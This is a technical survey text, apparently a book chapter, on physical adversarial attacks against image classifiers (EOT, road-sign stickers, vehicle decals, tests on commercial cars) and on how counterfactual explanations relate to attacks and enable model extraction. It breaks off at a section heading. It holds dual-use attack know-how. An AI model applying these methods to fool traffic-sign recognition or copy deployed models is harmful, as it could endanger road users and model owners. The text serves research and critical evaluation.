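Suppose an attack raises one pixel by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16. A camera pixel that covers both records their average, so the change disappears. If the attack instead raises both by 16, the average also rises by 16 and the change survives. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) say this mixing of neighbouring colours is why adversarial patterns weaken when the camera moves further away or software resizes the image.

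A photograph can lose much of a printed pattern's detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes a decal two metres wide, designed as a grid of 256 by 256 cells. At the height the decal was designed for, each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of the vehicle, or about seven cells, in each direction, so it averages around 50 cells.

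Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler transformations digitally to 1,000 images, with a budget of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and less than 20% of least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% to 90% of examples from the iterative methods, though none destroyed every example. This fits the averaging account, because changing brightness leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels almost intact, while blur removes them.

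### Averaging over many views

An attacker who knows roughly what the camera will do can include it in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced *expectation over transformation* (EOT) for this purpose, before Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned it against randomised defences. Instead of making one image score highly for a target class $c$, EOT makes the average over many transformed versions score highly:

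$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

Here $T$ is now a probability distribution over transformations, such as rotations and changes of distance or lighting, and $t$ is one draw from it. The second term penalises the visible difference between the altered and original objects, measured after the transformation. Athalye and colleagues measure $d$ in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences.

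The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $n$ transformations gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i^{\top}\, \nabla_z \log P(c \mid z)\Big|_{z = t_i(x')}$$

The matrix $A_i$ holds the rate at which each transformed pixel changes with each original pixel, so multiplying the gradient for the transformed image by the transpose of $A_i$ gives the gradient for the original. Many transformations have the form $t(x) = Ax + b$, so $A$ is known exactly. The same holds for a coloured texture on a three-dimensional object, because each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture cells plus a constant. The weights depend on the object's pose, so the program recomputes them for each new pose.

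Each iteration draws new random transformations and averages the gradients over them, including the gradient of the distance penalty. It then takes a step and clips the result to valid colours. The OPS attack in the previous section averages gradients in much the same way, but aims to fool unseen models.

The three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier illustrates the effect of averaging. The gap is its cat score minus its dog score, $3x_1 - 4x_2 + x_3$, so a negative gap means "dog". Suppose the camera either records the image as it is or shifts every pixel one place to the right, moving the last pixel to the front. The table gives the gap in both views with a budget of 0.2 and no distance penalty.

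| Change to the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | Gap, original view | Gap, shifted view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attack on the original view alone: (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack on the average of both views: (+0.11, +0.2, −0.2) | −0.17 | −0.64 |

The single-view attack produces a large error in the original view but makes the classifier *more* confident of "cat" in the other. Averaging over the two views produces an error in both, but the error in the original view is much smaller. Fooling the classifier in both views also takes a larger change. A change of 0.0625 is enough to reach a tie in the original view, but a tie in both requires a change of at least 0.1. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger and more visible change. If the range is too wide, there may be no adversarial example.

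### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. Inception v3 classified each adversarial image as its target class under an average of 96.4% of 1,000 random transformations. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

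"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on the textures of ten simulated objects. Each object was given 20 target classes, which produced 200 altered textures, and each texture was rendered in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 83.4%, but the rate was much lower for some textures.

The physical test used two colour 3D prints, a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball as "espresso". The simulated transformations now also covered camera noise, lighting from half to twice normal brightness, and the printer's poor colour reproduction, modelled as errors in each colour channel. The test used 100 photographs of each object, taken from different sides and heights.

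| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly in every photo, so the textures caused these errors. The other wrong answers were often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The experiment shows that a fixed object can fool a known network from most directions. Two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works, and the results for these two differed widely.

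### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Their method also averages over many views, but it uses real photographs of a sign from different distances and angles as well as synthetic changes. It alters only chosen parts of the sign, so that the result looks like stickers or graffiti, and it penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

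The researchers trained two small road-sign classifiers, one on 17 common American signs and the other on a German dataset with American stop signs added. They then tried to make the classifiers label a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the driving test, they filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

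An attack counted as successful only if the classifier also read a clean sign correctly from the same position. This fixes the weakness of the destruction rate by excluding errors caused by the camera alone.

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-size printed poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
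| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some attacks in the stationary tests succeeded only by a small margin. When the sign with abstract stickers was photographed from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the first classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and "stop" a probability of 0.31.

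Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign from its photo by hand to match the images used in the attack. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images classified as the target class fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second, although 90% and 100% of the images, respectively, were still misclassified. They also had full access to both classifiers. These only had to classify signs that were already cropped, whereas a car needs a *detector*, which finds and classifies signs in the whole scene.

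### Separating the pattern from the object

To find out how much a sticker's optimised pattern contributes to an attack, an experimenter needs to test a sticker of the same size without the pattern. A clean sign is not a complete control, because any sticker covers part of the sign.

Shrestha and colleagues did this in September 2026 for decals on the roofs and cargo beds of vehicles viewed from above. They used simulated aerial images of three vehicles that had played no part in making the decals, and counted only vehicles that the model had located in the clean image. They then subtracted the success rate of an unoptimised design of the same size:

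$$\text{net success} = \text{success rate of the decal} - \text{success rate of the control}$$

Net success against the object detectors was low, at most 2.6 percentage points. One decal hid 5.3% of the vehicles from the FCOS detector, but the control hid 4.9%. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine tenths of the detectors' raw failure rates to the presence of an object, but in their figures, the control accounts for only a little over a third of the rate for Faster R-CNN.

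Covering part of the vehicle accounted for much less of the decal's success on models that label every pixel. On DeepLabv3, one such model, the decal succeeded on 76.8% of vehicles and the control on 17.3%. The optimised pattern therefore had a large effect on some models. Comparing the decal's raw success rates alone could not have separated this effect from that of covering part of the vehicle.

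Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours their printer could produce. The printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. Restricting the attack to the printed colours had mixed effects. Over three repeated runs, the restricted decal was clearly more effective than one made with an ordinary digital palette against three of the six models trained to label pixels. It was clearly less effective against a model that takes text prompts and against two of the four detectors. In their tests, neither the lower saturation nor the smaller number of colours explained the gains.

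For the physical test, they put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. In the 21 pairs of clean and altered photos within the simulated range of heights, the decal never succeeded. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 13.3% for 21 trials. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%, so the test cannot show that the decals work less well in reality than in simulation. The limit is also too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions under different lighting. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%. The decal did succeed once at a closer distance, outside the simulated range, and Shrestha and colleagues report that case separately.

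### One patch, many views

The success rate also depends on the camera's position. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the success rate against one model was 28.9% when the camera pointed almost straight down and zero when the angle exceeded 60 degrees from vertical. In near-vertical views, it fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres.

Photographing a patch from hundreds of positions is slow, so many researchers instead paste a digitally rotated and resized patch onto an image. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares this flat overlay with a more realistic simulation. The program builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attaches the patch to an object in it, and renders the scene from any camera position. The patch itself stays the same across positions, as it would in reality.

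They tested both methods against printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, with about 305 images per scene and a vision transformer as the classifier. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of images the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Camera position | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
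| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.89 | 61.63 | 55.60 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All positions | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

The overlay greatly overestimated the patch's success in close, oblique views, where the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this error to the overlay keeping too much of the patch's front-facing appearance. But angle alone cannot explain the printed patch's failure, because the printed patch had its highest success rate at the same angles from 1 to 3 metres away.

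Yuan and Zhang summarise AdvScene's accuracy as 99.30% consistency, which is 100 minus the difference between the two overall rates. This figure overstates the accuracy because overestimates in some positions can cancel underestimates in others. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the patch's success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, so they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

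Their larger simulations, on 59 object-centred scenes and 28 driving scenes, found that patches tended to work best near the view used to make them. Patches made without EOT almost never worked from other views. Simulating changes in geometry, such as rotation, perspective and scale, accounted for most of EOT's benefit, while simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. By contrast, blur destroyed most iterative examples in the 2016 tests, perhaps because the attacks were quite different. Kurakin and colleagues photographed faint changes from roughly one angle, whereas a patch can change its pixels freely but has to work from many angles.

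To make their tests repeatable, Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people, so that they could swap the patch without moving anything else. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below, and compared each patch with a blank screen and with random noise. These baselines matter because the detector's confidence also fell for an unpatched cut-out as the camera moved away.

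Bagley and colleagues' patches group neighbouring pixels into larger single-colour areas, so that less of the pattern disappears with distance. These patches suppressed detection more than an earlier design in most positions, but the results still changed sharply from one distance to the next. The team also physically tested the patches on detectors not used to make them, but write only that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Leaving out such results makes physical attacks look more transferable than they are. Showing the patches on a screen also removes printing from the test, so the protocol is better for comparing patches than for predicting how well a printed one would work.

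### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

A commercial car's perception system differs from a research classifier in its model and the software around it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one such system in real driving, and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

Attacks were much less successful in later tests on several cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one from the same family as Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and generated each using two public surrogate detectors. They drove at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park on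 sunny afternoons. The cars recognised clean signs in every run.

Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both using the stop sign and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on unseen research models. Those reported rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

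Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it includes all sales by five brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four brands.

In tests, three of the four cars remembered signs. A sign was shown to such a car for one second and then hidden for a minute. When the car drove past the spot, it still responded as if the sign were there. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once.

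This can make success rates per video frame misleading. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments. It hides a sign for the whole approach with probability $p^n$, while a false sign appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten moments and $p = 0.9$, hiding succeeds only 35% of the time. With $p = 0.5$, hiding succeeds 0.1% of the time and a false sign appears 99.9% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. When Wang and colleagues recalculated some published attacks to account for memory, success rates fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

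Poor transfer from the surrogate detectors probably also caused many of the attacks' failures on the road. Memory does not fully explain them, because the car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory.

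## Why the same search in pixel space gives poor explanations

The same gradient search can be used for attacks and for explanations, but on images its results are usually more useful to an attacker, who only needs the classifier to give a wrong answer. An explanation has to show a change that a person can recognise and learn from.

### The objective and its distance

Wachter and colleagues look for a counterfactual $x'$ by solving

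$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

This is the first section's formula with squared error as the loss and $y'$ as the desired output. If the maximum over $\lambda$ is taken literally, any output other than $y'$ gets an infinite penalty, so the solution is the nearest input whose output is exactly $y'$. In practice, $\lambda$ is raised in stages, which approximates this solution.

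As a first choice of distance, they suggest the Manhattan distance with each feature $k$ divided by its median absolute deviation:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90 thousand pounds, the median is 30 and the deviations are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, so the MAD is 10. A rise of £5,000 then adds 0.5 to the distance. Raising the top income to £900,000 would not change the MAD, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation.

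Like the plain Manhattan distance, this distance favours changing few features. With a linear score, the search changes the feature with the largest product of weight and $\text{MAD}_k$, and changes others only if that feature reaches a limit.

In the law-school example from the first section, the explanations found with this distance changed both race and exam score for the two Black students listed. One of these students would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28 and with race set to "white", which shows that the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. For example, the explanations for the white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network.

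### The same objective on an image

Suppose the earlier colour image, with 150,528 values and a linear score whose weights all have magnitude 0.01, is 5.9 short of the target score. Under squared Euclidean distance, the best solution changes every value by 1/255, a single brightness level, and reaches the target at a squared distance of 2.3. Repainting a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, with each of its 7,500 colour values changing by 0.5, would give a squared distance of 1,875. Minimising the distance therefore favours the invisible change, whose squared distance is about 800 times smaller, even if the repainted patch also reaches the target.

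Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, write that standard gradient-based counterfactual methods tend to produce adversarial examples on images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, rule out using adversarial attacks directly as explanations because people see the changes as noise. *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (2020) reports that two earlier counterfactual methods produced adversarial images of handwritten digits, which made it hard to see which regions distinguish one digit from another.

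Wachter and colleagues anticipated the difficulty and gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. Most attacks use distances that spread small changes over many variables, and the altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real ones. They argued that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as being close to the original input. They thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better characterise real images.

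Their own distance is also hard to apply to images. It divides by the MAD, which is zero whenever more than half of the examples share a value, as they do for many background pixels in scans of digits.

### Changing a 4 into a 9

An example shows how much a better distance can help. The input is a scan of a 4 with an open top, and a linear score is positive for "9" and negative for "4". Ten black pixels with weights of 0.3 lie in the gap at the top, and whitening all of them would close the gap and make the digit look like a 9. Another 600 black background pixels have weights of 0.05, and the remaining pixels have no effect. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the score starts at −3. For each distance, the table gives the nearest image with a score of zero.

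| Distance | Change to each gap pixel | Change to each background pixel | Share of the score change from the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum change | 0.091 | 0.091 | 9% |
| Euclidean | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 37.5% |
| Manhattan | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The maximum-change solution is a faint haze over the picture, and the Euclidean solution adds a grey smudge in the gap. Only the Manhattan solution adds the missing stroke. So far, this supports Wachter and colleagues' emphasis on the choice of distance.

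Now suppose that one pixel in the corner has a weight of 4. The Manhattan solution changes only that pixel, brightening it by 0.75. The change is simple, but the picture still shows the digit 4. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, object that changing few pixels does not ensure that the change means anything to a person. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was enough to make a network misclassify most images.

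Browne and Swift also reject the appeal to possible worlds. They argue that it is odd to call adversarial examples impossible when people constantly see manipulated images and adversarial examples can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. This reply is only partly convincing, because an image can exist and still be so unlike the training data that the classifier's answer on it is unreliable, which is closer to Wachter and colleagues' concern.

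### Three accounts of the difference

Freiesleben defines a *counterfactual* as the nearest input to which the model gives a different answer. An *adversarial* is any input within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ that both gets a different answer and is misclassified, meaning that the answer differs from the true label. A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual presented in a way that a person can understand.

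The main argument for this distinction uses a hypothetical image classifier that gives the true label to every image that has one. One can still search for the nearest image with a different label, and may find a 9 that resembles the original 3. But no adversarial example exists, because the classifier is never wrong. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are therefore different concepts, although a single image can be both. Freiesleben writes that researchers had largely overlooked misclassification as the distinguishing feature. However, *FOCUS* (2019), which introduced a counterfactual method for ensembles of decision trees, had already defined adversarial examples as counterfactuals with an incorrect new prediction. It described the main difference as one of intent, since adversarial examples are meant to fool the model and counterfactuals are meant to explain it.

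Closeness to the original input matters more for explanations than for attacks. Suppose the nearest accepted loan application has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher salary and a different gender. If the bank shows the more distant one, the applicant may conclude that gender affected the decision when it did not. An attacker does not need the nearest example and may even prefer a more distant one, because it is more likely to fool other models.

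Freiesleben's account also explains why image searches often end in errors. Training images cover a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be one the classifier never learned to handle. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relationships, and models tend to extrapolate better on it.

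A distance based on recognisable features, such as those in a network's later layers, might reduce the problem. Freiesleben doubts that this would solve it, since many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible distance between them should be small. In that case the classifier is partly at fault, because it has not learned the concepts that people use.

Browne and Swift instead regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. In their view, the two differ in the meaning of what changes. People already use concepts such as income and exam scores to discuss a decision, while the redness of one pixel doesn't help explain why a picture shows a building. They suggest that explanations could refer to a network's internal units if researchers knew what those units stood for. An explanation might then be that the network would have classified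 the picture as "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In 2020 few units had such a clear meaning. One unit, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compare the algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations with those that produce adversarial examples. They find that several popular counterfactual methods and attacks return nearly the same points, and ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation.

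### Testing the accounts on digits and loans

The table applies the first two accounts to the digit and to Freiesleben's two altered loan applications from the first section.

| Altered input and new answer | Is it adversarial, by Freiesleben's definition? | Does it explain, on Browne and Swift's account? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 4 with faint noise, now "9" | Yes, because it still shows a 4 | No, because the changed pixels mean nothing individually |
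| A 4 with its top closed, now "9" | No, because it shows a 9 | Yes, if someone describes the change as a stroke |
| Higher salary and one loan fewer, now accepted | No, if such an applicant deserves the loan | Yes |
| Two invented pets, now accepted | Yes, if the applicant does not deserve the loan | Yes, because it reveals that the system uses pets |

The digit example is a problem for Freiesleben's requirement that a counterfactual be as close as possible to the original. The faint haze and smudge are closer to the original in Euclidean distance than the complete stroke is, so the less readable image counts as the true counterfactual and the one a person would find most helpful does not. Freiesleben accepts that an input that is close but not closest can still be a relevant explanation, so the closeness condition matters less than the misclassification condition.

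Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires a true label, which is a problem in the loan cases. Browne and Swift observe that a lender's decision creates the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with. A bank could use repayment as the standard, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Without a true label, the invented pets cannot count as adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often costly or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. A change would then be adversarial if it altered something causally irrelevant, such as the number of pets, and this changed the model's answer without justification.

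The model also receives the same numbers whether the applicant lies about the pets or really adopts two. The statement that two pets would have secured the loan is true of the system and gives the applicant a good reason to contest the decision, but it also shows them how to cheat. Browne and Swift's account correctly classes the statement as informative, but provides no way to identify the fraud. Whether there is fraud depends on what the applicant does with the information, which supports the emphasis on intent in *FOCUS*.

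Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish between these cases, because the same algorithm could return all four inputs, given suitable distance measures and classifiers. Knowing which algorithm produced an input is therefore not enough to tell whether that input explains anything.

### When the two searches take the same step

Pawelczyk and colleagues' central result concerns a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Let $s$ be the target score and $m = s - f(x)$ the gap that the search has to close. They use a squared Euclidean distance and put $\lambda$ on the distance term, whereas Wachter and colleagues put it on the prediction term. The search then looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

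$$\min_{\delta}\; (w^\top\delta - m)^2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$w\,(w^\top\delta - m) + \lambda\,\delta = 0$$

For positive $\lambda$, this means that $\delta$ must be a multiple of $w$. Writing $\delta = a\,w$ turns the condition into $a\|w\|_2^2 - m + \lambda a = 0$, so

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\; w$$

The DeepFool step for the same score is $-f(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$. Both steps point along $w$. If the target score is zero, then $m = -f(x)$, and their lengths become equal as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The Carlini and Wagner attack also gives this step if its constant $c$ equals $m/\|w\|_2^2$.

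For any positive $\lambda$, the counterfactual step closes only part of the gap to the target, a share of $\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda + \|w\|_2^2)$. In the three-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, the dog score minus the cat score has the weights (−3, 4, −1), so $\|w\|_2^2$ is 26, and the gap to a tie is 0.5. With $\lambda = 26$ the step closes half the gap. With $\lambda = 0.26$ it closes 99%, but the output is still "cat". Changing the output therefore requires a target slightly past the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that $\lambda$ should increase until the score reaches the target. This is right for Wachter and colleagues' formula, but in the formula used here $\lambda$ has to decrease to bring the score closer to the target.

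In a preprint with the same title, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) instead gave an "optimal" value, $\lambda^* = \|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2 - 1)$, and said it made the step reach the target exactly. Their own formula for the step contradicts this. In the toy classifier, $\lambda^*$ is 1.04, which closes 96% of the gap. The mistake is in the appendix, where the proof drops a factor of $1/\lambda$ when inverting a matrix. They also noted that $\lambda^*$ is negative when $\|w\|_2^2$ is below 1, which would reward distance instead of penalising it. The published version restores the missing factor and lets $\lambda$ go to zero, so the equivalence with DeepFool holds in that limit.

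The equivalence also depends on using Euclidean distance. With the weighted Manhattan distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the search on a linear score generally changes one feature, while DeepFool's Euclidean step changes every feature with a non-zero weight.

### How closely the methods agree on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested the methods on three datasets of personal data, training a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. Adult contains 48,842 people, and the models predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains 10,000 defendants, and the models predict whether to release them on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications.

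The comparison used rank correlation, which measures whether two methods rank the changes to the features in the same order. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. One family of methods follows gradients in the original features and consists of Wachter and colleagues' search, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and DeepFool. The other family searches the codes of a generative model and consists of C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE, an attack. The table gives the average correlations between counterfactual methods and attacks.

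| Data and model | Wachter's search and Carlini–Wagner | Wachter's search and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE | Pairs from different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.74 |

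Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise within-family agreement as 0.90 to 1.00, but this range includes only the highest value for each counterfactual method. Across all same-family pairs, agreement ranges from 0.88 to 1.00. Each pair consists of one explanation method and one attack, and in every row, pairs from the same family agree more than pairs from different families. The search space therefore affected agreement more than whether a method was designed to explain or to attack.

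Some of this agreement was built into the experiment. C-CHVAE and NAE used the same encoder and decoder, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective when all features may change, as they could here. So a correlation near 1 between them mainly confirms that two versions of the same search behave alike.

The logistic-regression results are more informative. The model's score is linear, so by the formulas above Wachter's search, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack should all move along $w$ and rank the features identically. The measured correlations are 0.88 to 0.95, so the implementations depart from the theory even in the simplest case, perhaps because of limits on feature values or incomplete optimisation.

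A high rank correlation also doesn't show that two methods return the same point, since one could move twice as far as the other in the same direction. The experiments used only tabular data, the largest network had hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, and every method used Euclidean distance. They give good evidence that common algorithms are nearly interchangeable on small models of this kind, but no direct evidence about image classifiers that take pixels as input.

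### What a released counterfactual gives away

A good counterfactual can also help someone copy the model. An ordinary prediction shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but a counterfactual gives them a second point just across the boundary.

With a linear score and the Euclidean distance, one exact counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary. In the toy classifier, the nearest tie differs from the original image by (−0.058, 0.077, −0.019). This difference is proportional to the weights (−3, 4, −1), so it fixes the boundary's direction, and the counterfactual lies on the boundary, so it fixes the position. Anyone with both images can then predict every answer the classifier gives. A Manhattan counterfactual reveals less because it changes only one pixel and so supplies only a single point on the boundary. Fixing the boundary of a three-pixel classifier generally takes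 three such points.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. In one study, Aïvodji and colleagues copied a classifier for the Adult income dataset by training a new model on the original's predictions and counterfactuals. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases, although the attackers knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Even with no knowledge of the data distribution, their attack could beat an older method that used eight times as many labels and knew the full distribution. This comparison is better evidence than the 93% agreement, because most people in Adult earn less than $50,000 and a copy that always predicted a low income would also agree fairly often.

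Giving each person several different counterfactuals made copying the model even easier. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several because one explanation may depend on something the person cannot change. The DualCF method requests a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual, which yields points near the boundary on both sides.

Later attacks recover some models exactly. Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees and random forests from counterfactuals, in many settings with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method. Otto and colleagues recovered the parameters of linear classifiers from a few queries, assuming the service returns exact counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues note that a defence that looks for unusually many queries becomes less useful as attacks need fewer.

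Input gradients can reveal more about a model than labels alone. On handwritten digits, a copy trained with gradients needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 for one trained only on labels. A service that publishes saliency maps based on raw gradients may therefore also help people copy its model.

A copied model has gradients of its own, so an attacker can use it as the surrogate in the transfer attacks described earlier. Counterfactuals can also expose the training data. On HELOC, a home-loan dataset, an attack that used the distance to each counterfactual identified 5.13% of the training records at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though results in several tests on other datasets were little better than guessing.

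One defence adds random noise while generating the counterfactuals, so that they depend less on any individual record. In one study, this reduced the copied model's agreement with the original towards the level attackers reached without counterfactuals. A model's owner has to weigh that protection against the accuracy of the explanations, since a noisier counterfactual may no longer be the smallest change that would have altered the decision.

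## Searching for counterfactuals in a latent space

When the search adjusts a generative model's latent code instead of the pixels, every image it tries comes from the decoder, and a decoder trained on faces mostly produces faces.

### Counterfactual Attacks

Goldwasser and Hooker call their 2025 version of this search *Counterfactual Attacks*. It needs a classifier with a differentiable score $f$, an encoder $E$, a decoder $G$, a step size $\eta$ and a target score $y'$. It raises the score of an image $x$ as follows.

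1. Encode the image as $z = E(x)$.
2. Decode the code and read the classifier's score, $f(G(z))$.
3. If the score has reached $y'$, stop and return $G(z)$ as the counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, move the code along the gradient of the score, $z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$, and go back to the second line.

The search subtracts the gradient to lower a score. When there are several classes, it uses the gradient of the target class's score. The classifier and the decoder stay fixed. The images from the intermediate steps show a gradual change.

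Like BIM, the search recomputes the gradient at every step, but it does not take the gradient's sign or clip the result to a budget, so nothing limits how far the image can move from the original. The image stays close only because the search starts at the original and stops as soon as the score reaches the target.

Goldwasser and Hooker see the missing distance penalty as an advantage. They know of no sensible way to choose its weight $\lambda$ for images, and a pixel penalty discourages simple changes such as different lighting, which alters every pixel. But the search still needs a target and a step size, and both affect how far the image moves. There is some evidence that early stopping is enough to keep the image close to the original. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same search without a penalty. Their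 counterfactuals were much closer to their own originals than to other images of the original class, though this is a fairly weak test.

In their face experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. Adam's first step moves every code value by about the learning rate, in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the search begins more like BIM than it would with plain gradient steps.

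The loop starts from the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ rather than the image itself, so the counterfactual also contains any reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with the classifier. The loop may also run forever without reaching the target score, so Goldwasser and Hooker suggest stopping it after a large number of iterations. They criticise earlier methods for not guaranteeing the desired score, but their own method does not guarantee it either.

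### How the decoder changes the gradient

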